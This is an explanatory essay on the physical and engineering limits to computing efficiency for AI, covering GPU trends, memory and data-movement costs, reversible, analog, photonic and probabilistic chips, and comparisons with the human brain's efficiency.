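In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu statistically analyzed 1,948 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021 instead of using a formula for energy. They found that transistor size and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained almost all the growth in speed.

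They extended both trends until each hit a limit. They assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and will probably stop shrinking between that size and 3 nanometres. Designers can then still divide the same number of transistors among more cores, but each core needs a minimum number, and the lowest in the data was 600,000. Across 1,000 simulations, the median date was 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of adding cores. GPUs would level off at between 10^14 and 10^15 32-bit operations per second.

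Nvidia's specifications give the H100's general-purpose cores 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second at that precision, so the model allows a further speedup of 1.5 to 15 times. The model measures the speed of one chip, not its efficiency, so this result is weaker support for the pessimists than it may seem. The essay *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* calls parallelisation the most important mechanism behind AI's progress in hardware, software and data. In hardware, this means adding cores, which multiplies speed but saves no energy unless each core also becomes more efficient.

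Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list several omissions from their model, including chips stacked in layers and designs that need fewer transistors per core than any in the past. The model also leaves out tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. An ordinary core multiplies and adds one pair of numbers at a time. The first tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four matrices at once, performing 64 multiplications and additions per cycle. At 16-bit precision, the H100's tensor cores already reach 10^15 operations per second, the top of the model's range for general-purpose cores at 32 bits.

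The dates depend on another weak assumption, which is that the number in a manufacturing process's trade name gives the size of its transistors. In the past, that number tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor fairly well, but it is not a measurement, so physics does not require progress to stop when it reaches 0.7.

### What the latest chips achieve

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. For the fastest chip of each year, 16-bit operations per second per watt grew by 55 percent a year, doubling every 1.6 years. Ho and colleagues cite a slower doubling time of 2.7 years for 32-bit numbers.

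Part of the difference comes from the number formats used. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones. The 55 percent therefore includes gains from both the switch to shorter numbers and the arrival of tensor cores. They estimate that together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold, and neither can happen again.

Comparing two recent chips at the same precision removes the effect of using shorter numbers. The B300, from 2025, is the newest chip in their data and draws 1,100 watts. Its 16-bit speed below is half its 8-bit speed, the usual ratio on Nvidia's chips.

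| Chip | Precision | Peak operations per second | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| H100 (2022) | 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| B300 (2025) | 16-bit | about 2.25 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^12 |
| B300 (2025) | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 4.1 × 10^12 |
| B300 (2025) | 4-bit | 14 × 10^15 | 12.7 × 10^12 |

Efficiency rose ninefold from the H100 at 16 bits to the B300 at 4 bits. Better circuits and manufacturing contributed only a factor of about 1.45, or 13 percent a year, a rate that doubles efficiency every five to six years. The remaining factor of six came from shorter numbers and from Nvidia's decision to give the B300 extra 4-bit hardware. Two chips are a small sample, and a designer who cared more about 16-bit arithmetic could have built a better chip for it. Still, the gap between 13 and 55 percent is large enough to suggest that progress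 in the circuits themselves has slowed.

Nvidia mixes number formats when it reports its progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, is based on comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They consider it implausible that number formats will keep getting shorter.

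Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, still uses 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that each Rubin package will perform 50 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second, 3.6 times as many as the B300. It has two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, each as large as chipmaking equipment can print. Separate dies handle communication, which frees space on the compute dies. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin. If Rubin draws twice the B300's power, it would achieve 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, 1.8 times the B300's efficiency, without using shorter numbers.

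All these figures are peak speeds divided by rated power, taken from manufacturers' specifications. A chip doing real work completes fewer operations per second.

The B300's energy efficiency at 4 bits could improve by a factor of 370 before reaching the CMOS ceiling, more than the factor of 207 that Ho and colleagues calculated for the older H100 at 16 bits. The difference arises because they assume that a 4-bit operation needs only a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, while on the B300 it needs about a sixth. Some of the possible improvement at 4 bits would therefore come from making chips save as much energy with short numbers as multiplier circuits allow.

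### The cost of moving data

The ceiling of Ho and colleagues includes the wires inside an arithmetic unit but not the longer trip to and from memory. Their paper lists typical energies for both:

| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | about 0.15 picojoules |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 picojoules |
| Reading one bit from external memory | about 5 picojoules |

Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^−12 joules), as much energy as 530 operations, so a chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times before fetching the next. Matrix multiplication makes this possible, but a chatbot answering one person at a time uses each of its parameters only once for every word it produces. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that each fetched parameter is used for all of them.

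As arithmetic becomes more efficient, memory takes up a larger share of a chip's energy use. At the CMOS ceiling, a 4-bit operation would take 2.1 × 10^−16 joules. If memory still needed 5 picojoules per bit, a chip would have to perform about 94,000 operations for every 4-bit number it fetched to keep memory's share of the energy to half. For most AI work to come near the ceiling, memory would have to improve along with the circuits.

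Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the 16-bit speed of the leading chips grew by 69 percent a year, while the rate at which they could read external memory grew by 30 percent. The number of operations a chip can perform for each byte it reads therefore doubled every 2.6 years, rising more than 100-fold between 2007 and 2025. Memory bandwidth per watt grew by 19 percent a year, helped by a switch in 2016 to memory chips stacked in layers.

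Moving data farther also takes more time. At the H100's clock speed, light in a vacuum travels only 16 centimetres per cycle, and signals in a chip's wires are slower. Thinner wires do not reduce this delay, because it is proportional to a wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, and thinning the wire raises its resistance faster than it lowers its capacitance.

These delays add up when thousands of chips train one AI system. In each training step, the chips pass a batch of data through the system's layers in order, exchange their results and update the parameters. The next step cannot begin until the update is complete. Adding chips gives each one less arithmetic per step, but the chips must still exchange results, and every exchange takes some minimum time.

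In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a three-month training run could become given the limits on moving data. Above about 10^28 FLOP, chips would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Above about 10^31 FLOP, the run could not finish in three months even if its owners accepted very inefficient use of the chips. The first threshold is about 20 times the computation used to train Grok 4, and the second is about 20,000 times.

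Both thresholds are design limits. Developers could move them by processing more data in each step or by building AI systems with fewer, wider layers, provided the systems still learned as well. Faster connections between chips and a longer training run would also help.

### Dettmers and his critics

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, bases a broader argument on the time and energy it takes to move data. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, posted in December 2025, he claims that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do everything humans can.) Dettmers knows the hardware well, having made his name with methods for running AI systems on numbers stored in fewer bits.

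He argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less to help move data. For example, a chip's caches, the small memories close to its arithmetic units, all use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower because their contents are physically further away. Memory now fills most of a chip's area. Designers could easily add more arithmetic units, but the memory could not supply them with data.

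Dettmers says GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that engineers could add only once, such as 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, stacked memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Dettmers, whose own research found which short number formats work best, expects further changes to trade memory use against speed without improving both. Better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres will still help, but he thinks those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

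AI has always needed exponentially more computation to improve steadily, he argues, and better GPUs used to offset much of the cost. Without them, companies have to pay for the full exponential increase. He expected this kind of scaling to last one more year, or perhaps two.

The comparison between the H100 and the B300 supports part of Dettmers's argument. Efficiency at constant precision rose by only 13 percent a year, and chips are already close to using the shortest useful number formats. Memory trends also support him, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by less than 6 percent a year. They found much faster growth in arithmetic, with 16-bit operations per dollar rising by about 37 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, though this includes gains from the features that Dettmers regards as used up.

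Dettmers's claim that no further features will follow has weaker support. He lists stacked memory among the one-time improvements, but manufacturers have improved it through several generations since 2016. Engineers could also introduce FinFETs and high-k insulators only once, yet chips kept improving for two decades through a series of such changes. Dettmers also writes that digital computation is close to its physical limits, but his evidence concerns chips that keep memory and arithmetic separate. The roadmap's values still leave room for those chips to improve by a factor of five to ten, and Ho and colleagues' ceiling leaves room for far more.

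Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied a week later in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is also a vice-president at Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI and so stands to gain from optimism about AI. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises the essay, he argues that current software wastes most of what chips can do. Large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20 percent of the chips' peak speed, and the figure is often below 10 percent when AI systems answer users.

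Perfect software could therefore speed up training by a factor of five at most, and answering users by a factor of more than ten. Like the features on Dettmers's list, this gain is available only once. The percentages also make it look easier to obtain than it is, because chips often sit idle waiting for data, the problem Dettmers started from. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again based his case on the movement of data between memory and processor, and Fu based his on the performance that software leaves unused.

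Fu also argues that even if chip designers made no further progress, AI companies would keep benefiting for some years as they installed existing chips and learned to use them better. Developers had trained the AI systems of late 2025 on older chips and had not yet produced any using clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest ones.

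## Test results from chips built on other principles

The ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated applies to digital chips that lose their signal energy as heat and keep memory separate from logic. Engineers have built other devices that recover the signal energy, compute inside the memory, or compute with light or random noise. Most are small test circuits, and many of the most impressive figures come from simulations rather than measurements.

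### Moving charge slowly

An ordinary logic gate sends a 1 by connecting a wire to the power supply. The wire and the transistors attached to it have a capacitance C, which charges through a resistance R. Because the full supply voltage V appears across the resistance at first, ½CV² of energy turns into heat while the wire charges. The wire stores the same amount, which also becomes heat when the gate connects the wire to ground.

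Adiabatic circuits avoid most of this loss:

1. The supply starts at the wire's own voltage and rises gradually. The voltage across the resistance stays small, so little energy turns into heat.
2. The wire holds its value while the next stage of the circuit uses it.
3. The supply voltage falls gradually and the charge flows back. An inductor, which is a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field, keeps the energy for the next cycle.

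A circuit can return the charge this way only if it still holds the information about which wires are charged. Designers therefore combine adiabatic charging with reversible logic, which keeps that information and so also avoids the Landauer limit. *Adiabatic CMOS* (Hänninen, Snider and Lent, 2014) simulated a scheme in which every stage holds its value until the later stages have finished, and the stages then switch off in reverse order.

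If the voltage rises steadily over a time t much longer than RC, the heat from charging the wire is about

CV² × RC/t

For example, a wire with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad (10^−15 farads), a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a supply of 1 volt has an RC of 10 picoseconds and a CV² of 1,000 attojoules. Charging it abruptly loses 500 attojoules. Raising the voltage over 0.2 nanoseconds loses about 50 attojoules, and over 2 nanoseconds about 5. Slowing the ramp tenfold therefore cuts the loss about tenfold, but the circuit also does a tenth as much work per second, so the same throughput requires ten times as many circuits.

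### The price of slower chips

Like chips run at a lower voltage, adiabatic chips save electricity at the expense of more hardware. Suppose one had the H100's speed, its price of $30,000 and its five-year electricity bill of $3,000, and its owner could trade speed for energy as in the example. With the chips running ten times slower, the owner would need ten of them, which adds $270,000 to the purchase cost and saves $2,700 of electricity. In general, slowing the chips by a factor of n saves money only if

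price of one chip < electricity bill at full speed ÷ n

For a tenfold slowdown, the chip would have to cost less than $300.

Hannah Earley, the chief technology officer of Vaire Computing, a London company that develops reversible chips, described the same trade-off more favourably. According to FirstPrinciples, she said that halving the clock speed reduces energy by a factor of four. That factor applies to power, because each operation uses half the energy and the chip performs half as many operations per second. Two slow chips together do as much work per second as one fast chip and use half the power.

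Frank, who now works at Vaire, acknowledged in a 2021 talk that cost is usually lowest when buyers spend similar amounts on hardware and energy. AI companies spend far more on hardware, so slower chips do not suit them now. He expects this to change because manufacturing can keep getting cheaper, while the energy needed for conventional computing cannot fall below a minimum. Slower chips could also become worthwhile sooner where power is scarce, as on a spacecraft or at a data centre that cannot get a larger grid connection.

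Reversible logic requires additional wires, produces unwanted outputs and needs extra steps to undo intermediate results, according to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits. The paper concludes that adiabatic chips best suit repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. The matrix multiplications in AI fit that description well.

Slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because a slower operation gives leakage current more time to flow. In the simulations by Hänninen and colleagues, transistors with 32-nanometre features saved about a factor of ten. Their forecast of savings up to 20,000-fold depends on new kinds of low-leakage transistor. Any ordinary gates left in the circuit also limit the saving. If 15 percent of the switching still loses all its energy, the total loss from switching can fall by a factor of 6.7 at most.

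### What adiabatic test chips have achieved

Measurements on real chips cover a wide range:

| Test chip | Feature size | Measured result | Inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic circuits by Amirante and colleagues | 130 nm | About 5 times less energy | Not stated |
| Boost Logic gates | 130 nm | 60% of charge recovered at 850 MHz | On the chip |
| Pattern-recognition array | 350 nm | 25 times less energy | Off the chip |
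| Vaire's Ice River, adder | 22 nm | 1.41 times less energy at 500 MHz | On the chip |

The first result comes from *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023), which also cites simulations of a different adiabatic design that cut energy use about tenfold. *Energy-Efficient GHz-Class Charge-Recovery Logic* describes the Boost Logic chip. It also reports a fivefold energy saving for a multiplier made from the same gates, but that figure comes from a simulation in which each result took three times as long to appear.

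Karakiewicz, Genov and Cauwenberghs (2007) reported the largest energy saving in *480-GMACS/mW Resonant Adiabatic Mixed-Signal Processor Array for Charge-Based Pattern Recognition*. Their chip contained 131,072 identical cells and recognised faces in images. It was powered through an inductor, which exchanges energy efficiently with the capacitance connected to it at only one frequency. That frequency shifts if the capacitance changes, but the chip's total capacitance hardly varied because so many cells worked in parallel. Ordinary logic is harder to power through an inductor because the number of wires that need charging changes with the data.

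Vaire tested Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank told the magazine that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. (Boost Logic had inductors on the chip but did not use reversible logic.)

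All of Ice River's figures are company claims. Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reports that simulations done before the chip arrived had predicted it would recycle half the energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, gives an energy saving of 1.77 times for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 times for the adder. These correspond to 44 and 29 percent less energy, so the saving was smaller for the circuit that performed computation.

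The result shows that a chip can recover more energy than its power supply wastes. Failure here would have ended the project. But the result provides little evidence about a competitive AI processor. Earley told Clarke that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that its second chip would aim for competitive speed, power and size. The 1.41-fold gain is also small. Nvidia's chips improved by 13 percent a year at constant precision between the H100 and the B300, and at that rate ordinary chips would match the gain in under three years. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) calls Vaire's component promising but notes that further demonstrators must follow.

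### The missing power supply

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen past programmes that built adiabatic CMOS chips for reversible computing. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to circuits complex enough to sell, a failure DeBenedictis attributes to the inductors.

Adiabatic logic takes in about as much power as ordinary logic and saves energy only by returning most of it. For an AI chip, the inductors would have to receive and return energy at around a kilowatt, in cycles of about a nanosecond. An inductor circuit with a large quality factor, Q, loses roughly 2π/Q of its stored energy per cycle, so it needs a Q of about 60 to lose only 10 percent. Coils built on ordinary chips often have a Q of around 10, which means losing almost half the energy in each cycle.

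Published energy savings can leave out losses in the power supply. *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics* (2019) warned that nobody had perfected energy-recycling power supplies, so existing adiabatic systems would only move energy from the circuit to the supply, where it would become heat. Vaire's test of Ice River is more informative than a test of a logic circuit alone because Vaire compared the power lost in the resonator, which recycles the energy, with the power lost in a conventional driver.

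DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which store energy in the motion of electrons and can be much smaller than ordinary inductors. He calculates that converting a chip like Nvidia's B200 would still take hundreds of inductor layers. He considers the electronics that control quantum computers a more realistic first use, since they already run at very low temperatures and would need only one layer.

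Frank and Lewis (2022), in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, estimated that adiabatic switching could in principle let a chip do up to 100 times as much switching within its power limit. Their slides list the need for better resonators, the distribution of power signals and the overheads of reversible logic among the unsolved engineering problems.

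### Superconducting logic and the energy of cooling

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so they can move signals with very little loss. In adiabatic superconducting logic, a small loop stores a bit as the direction of its current. A separate, slowly changing current reshapes the loop's energy landscape from one valley into two, and a weak input signal determines which valley the loop settles in. Reversing the change returns most of the energy.

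Researchers at Yokohama National University have developed these circuits furthest. In 2020 they reported a 4-bit microprocessor with more than 20,000 Josephson junctions, the switches of superconducting electronics, and ran its data-processing section, built on a separate chip, at up to 2.5 gigahertz. They put the energy use at 1.4 zeptojoules per operation of each junction. That is below the Landauer limit at room temperature, but the limit is about 70 times lower at the chip's temperature of around 4 K, so the result does not violate it.

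The figure of 1.4 zeptojoules doesn't include cooling. To allow for it, Frank multiplied the figure by 1,000, which gives 1.4 attojoules. That is still about 35 times less than the roughly 50 attojoules that a switch in an H100 uses, although one logic gate needs several junctions.

The Yokohama group has also built reversible versions and checked that they give correct results. Their energy figures come from simulations, in which the circuits lose less energy than the Landauer limit at 4 K when they run at about 10 megahertz. With cooling included, each operation would use at most 0.04 attojoules, over 1,000 times less than a switch in the H100. But the circuits would run about 180 times slower, so they would need correspondingly more hardware for the same throughput. An AI processor would also need a lot of memory, and nobody has made superconducting memory nearly as dense as the memory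 in ordinary computers.

### Analog computing inside the memory

Analog in-memory chips save the energy of fetching numbers from memory by multiplying them where they are stored. In a common design, each cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance, and the chip applies the inputs as voltages. The current through each cell is its conductance times its voltage, so it represents the product of the parameter and the input. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a digital number.

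Karakiewicz and colleagues' array combined this approach with adiabatic charging. Each cell held a packet of charge that shifted sideways if the stored bit and the input bit were both 1, which slightly changed the voltage of a shared line. The packet then moved back, so the operation was reversible. The array achieved 4.8 × 10^14 multiply-and-add steps per joule, or about 10^15 operations if each step counts as two. Its 1-bit operations were therefore about 75 times as efficient as the B300's 4-bit operations. A 4-bit multiplication takes roughly 16 one-bit multiplications, which reduces the advantage to about five times, before counting any energy used to combine the results.

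IBM tested a larger design with multi-level memory cells and published the results in Nature Electronics in 2023. The chip had 64 cores, each with a grid of 256 by 256 weights. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, it performed 2.5 × 10^12 operations per joule in its more accurate mode and 9.8 × 10^12 in its faster one. The accurate mode is slightly less efficient than the H100 at 8 bits, while the faster mode is about 2.4 times as efficient as the B300. IBM's chip used an older manufacturing process than either Nvidia chip.

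The comparison covers only matrix multiplication, and IBM's chip held only about 4.2 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 240,000 such chips to hold all its parameters. High precision is also difficult for analog chips, because halving the error from random noise by averaging takes four times as many readings. Each additional bit of accuracy can therefore quadruple the energy used. Many AI systems can work at low precision when answering users, but training them usually requires higher precision.

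### Computing with light

Photonic processors also multiply by physical means. In one design, the brightness of a beam represents an input, a modulator dims the beam in proportion to a parameter, and a detector adds the light from several beams. Light can carry many signals through one channel at once and does not have to charge a wire. However, the chip still stores its data electronically and must convert it to light and back.

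In a 2025 Nature paper, the American company Lightmatter reported one of the most complete tests. Its photonic processor combined six chips in one package and ran standard AI models for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips on many tasks. According to the company, it performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 8 × 10^11 operations per joule. That is just under 60 percent of the H100's peak efficiency at 16 bits. The comparison is approximate because the number formats differ, but the processor had not yet shown an energy advantage.

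### Computing with noise

Some AI methods need many random samples, for example to generate images or estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Ordinary chips generate these samples with long sequences of exact arithmetic. Probabilistic or "thermodynamic" chips instead use the random motion of electrons, and their circuits determine how likely each outcome is.

The American company Normal Computing built a circuit board with eight coupled electrical oscillators and described it in Nature Communications in 2025. Noise made the voltages fluctuate, and the strength of the couplings determined how the fluctuations in different oscillators were related. The researchers recorded the voltages to draw random samples and invert eight-by-eight matrices. An ordinary laptop does this almost instantly, so the experiment tested the principle. The company announced in August 2025 that it had sent the design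 of its first silicon chip, CN101, for manufacture.

Extropic, another American company, uses transistor circuits that produce random bits with an adjustable probability. In a 2025 paper, its researchers estimated that a computer built from these circuits could match a GPU on a simple image-generation test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. They had built and measured the random-bit circuit, but the energy estimate came from a model of a complete computer that did not yet exist. The estimate was also for a type of AI model designed around random sampling. Large language models mostly perform matrix multiplication, which faster random bits do not replace, so they would need a different design to benefit in the same way.

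## The human brain as a measured comparison

The brain also computes differently from a digital chip, but it runs a whole human mind rather than a small test circuit, so it proves that a machine with its performance per watt is possible. More efficient machines may also be possible, because evolution could build only with living cells, which have to grow, feed and repair themselves at 37 °C, and it had no way to make copper wires or superconductors. The brain therefore sets a lower bound on the maximum efficiency that physics allows, and an upper bound has to come from another argument.

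### Twenty watts and an uncertain number of operations

The brain's power use is the easier half of the comparison. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), the brain makes up 2 percent of body weight and uses 20 percent of the body's energy. The usual figure for its power is 20 watts, and *Information Thermodynamics*, a review of the physics of neural computation, gives a range of 10 to 20 watts. Estimates of glucose consumption agree with this. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates that the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 62 grams of glucose a day, or 249 kilocalories, which is about 12 watts.

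Neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can simply count a brain's FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked instead how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks equally well, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and considered four methods:

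1. The mechanistic method estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. For example, suppose the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 electrical spikes per second, and modelling a spike's effect takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith found this range plausible.
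2. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job AI systems can already approximate, such as the retina or visual cortex, and scales up. He gave it less weight, because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.
3. The limit method divides the brain's power by the Landauer limit. According to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a preprint on the physics of self-measuring systems, 20 watts at body temperature pays for at most 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing the equivalent of more FLOP than that. Reversible computing would escape this bound, and Carlsmith did not consider the method airtight.
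4. The communication method uses the rate at which signals travel through the brain. He described it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. A computer might need fewer operations than he estimated if it used a better method than the brain's.

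### The brain beside a chip

At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain's efficiency is

10^15 FLOP per second ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

The table compares his plausible range with Nvidia's B300, which reaches about 2.0 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits and 12.7 × 10^12 at 4 bits.

| FLOP per second to match the brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | Against the B300 at 16 bits | Against the B300 at 4 bits |
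|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | Chip 4 times better | Chip 25 times better |
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | Brain 2.5 times better | Chip 2.5 times better |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | Brain 25 times better | Brain 4 times better |
| 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | Brain 250 times better | Brain 40 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | Brain 2,500 times better | Brain 400 times better |

Carlsmith doesn't specify a precision for his FLOP, so either column could be the right one. If synapses work at around 4 bits, as some AI hardware does, the brain's lead at the central estimate is only fourfold, and Nvidia's Rubin chips would cut it to about twofold.

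*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that the brain is between 1.5 and 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI hardware. The lead is this large because the paper starts the brain's range at 10^15 instead of 10^13, and because it assumes chips achieve 10^12 FLOP per joule, well below their peak, to allow for memory traffic, idle time and cooling. That allowance is reasonable, since real chips do fall far short of their specifications, but the brain has overheads too. It needs the heart, lungs and gut to keep it running, and the whole body uses five times as much energy as the brain.

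The brain's clearest advantage is in memory. A synapse stores its own strength, while a chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them. At 5 picojoules per bit, fetching a new 4-bit number from external memory for each of 10^15 operations per second would take 20,000 watts, compared with about 80 watts for the arithmetic on a B300. Chips spread most of this energy use over many users, but a brain serves one person and uses only 20 watts.

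### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has worked on graphics processors and AI, argues that the brain is close to the best that physics allows for a computer of its size and power. He made the case at length in an essay called *Brain Efficiency*. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 post offering a reward for testing it, he summarised the argument roughly as follows:

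1. Computers consist of elements that cannot shrink below a few nanometres.
2. An element that works quickly and reliably must use several times the Landauer limit or more, because it has to overcome thermal noise.
3. A wire is a row of such elements that only pass a bit along. Wires that lose less energy exist, but they are bulky, like optical links, or slow.
4. Fully reversible computers would avoid these losses, but at a great cost in size, speed and sensitivity to errors.
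5. Given these constraints, the brain is near the Pareto frontier for a 10-watt computer, which means that no design could improve much on one of its qualities, such as energy use, without giving up another, such as speed or size.
6. Chips are approaching the same frontier from a different direction.

Cannell (2023) wrote *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects an AI to improve itself very rapidly and kill everyone. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, since neurons pump thousands of ions in and out to send each signal. If so, an AI would have enormous room to surpass the brain by redesigning its hardware. Cannell replied that this treats a synapse as a simple switch. In his view, a synapse multiplies a signal by a stored weight and also updates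 the weight, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping one bit. He concluded that a self-improving AI could gain little in computation per joule. He still expects AI to surpass people by thinking faster and using far more energy.

He also argued from the history of chips that if the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, engineers should have overtaken it easily before they ran out of ways to shrink transistors. This inference is weak, because chips are running into a design limit, which is little evidence of how close the brain is to a physical limit.

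### Wires and reliability

One participant in the prize discussion thought Cannell's treatment of wire losses was wrong, and a separate post in June 2023 covered the dispute. Treating a wire as a row of elements implies a minimum energy per nanometre. If each element is 5 nanometres long and loses 60 times the Landauer limit, the midpoint that Ho and colleagues used for a switch, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 35 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules). Charging a millimetre of wire on a present chip takes about 100 femtojoules, so the model looks realistic.

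But engineers can lower a wire's capacitance and voltage without changing the number of 5-nanometre segments. At the midpoint values Ho and colleagues used, the same millimetre of wire takes about 4 femtojoules, well below the supposed minimum. Thermal noise disturbs the charge on the wire as a whole, so reliability does not require a fixed amount of energy for every nanometre. Cannell's energy figure therefore fairly describes today's wires, but it is not a physical limit.

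The energy needed for reliability has a similar weakness as a limit, because a computer that recovers its signal energy need not lose it each time a bit changes. Cannell replies that this would take an exotic machine, and he excludes such machines. The organiser of the prize agreed with him, and found one early critique unconvincing because it relied on the possibility of reversible computers. But that exclusion makes Cannell's frontier a design limit too.

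A commenter doubted that neurons operate anywhere near a thermodynamic limit. Each signal across a synapse uses around 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries it, and sets thousands of ions moving that the cell must pump back, and none of these steps is reversible. Cannell replied that an analog multiplier needs many particles for its signal to stand out from the noise. The commenter answered that this did not explain why the number had to be as high as 10,000.

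Simple statistics partly support Cannell. If N particles act independently, the random error is about 1/√N, so 10,000 of them give an error of 1 percent, enough to distinguish about 100 levels. That is between 6 and 7 bits, within the 4 to 8 bits that Cannell thinks a synapse needs. However, neurons release neurotransmitter in packets of thousands of molecules, so the particles are not independent and the real precision is lower. A digital circuit can store any of 100 levels in seven two-state elements, so the need for thousands of particles comes from analog signalling.

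Cannell estimates that a brain uses 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in 30 years, or about 10^14 to 10^16 per second. At 20 watts, that is 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for ordinary CMOS chips without reversible logic, which is 9 to 940 times higher. Their ceiling leaves out the energy used to fetch data from memory, which would narrow the gap and might close it at the lower end. Even so, the ceiling is hard to reconcile with the claim that the brain is near the limit for conventional computers, unless the brain does the equivalent of about 10^17 FLOP per second.

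### Which efficiency matters

Many critics were willing to accept Cannell's physics but disputed what he concluded from it. One compared the brain to a bird, which may use fewer calories than a jet to fly a mile but cannot match the jet's speed or carry its passengers. Another pointed out that, unlike a human brain, an AI's computer could be the size of a factory.

Energy per thought may matter little because electricity is cheap. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in most rich countries. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough to run at most 250 million such machines, but he agreed that the supply of chips was by far the tighter constraint at the time. He added that energy efficiency matters more for robots because they must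 carry their own power supply.

This objection weakens Cannell's conclusion about AI more than the dispute over wires does. A limit on computation per joule restricts total computation only when energy is scarce, and 250 million machines that each matched a person would already be a very large workforce.

The prize's organiser admired the essay but felt unable to judge it. He offered $250, which a reader promised to match, for entries that engaged seriously with the technical claims and moved the debate forward. He said he would not decide who was right, so the award, announced on 24 July 2023, does not settle whether the brain is near a physical limit.

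### Where the brain's energy goes

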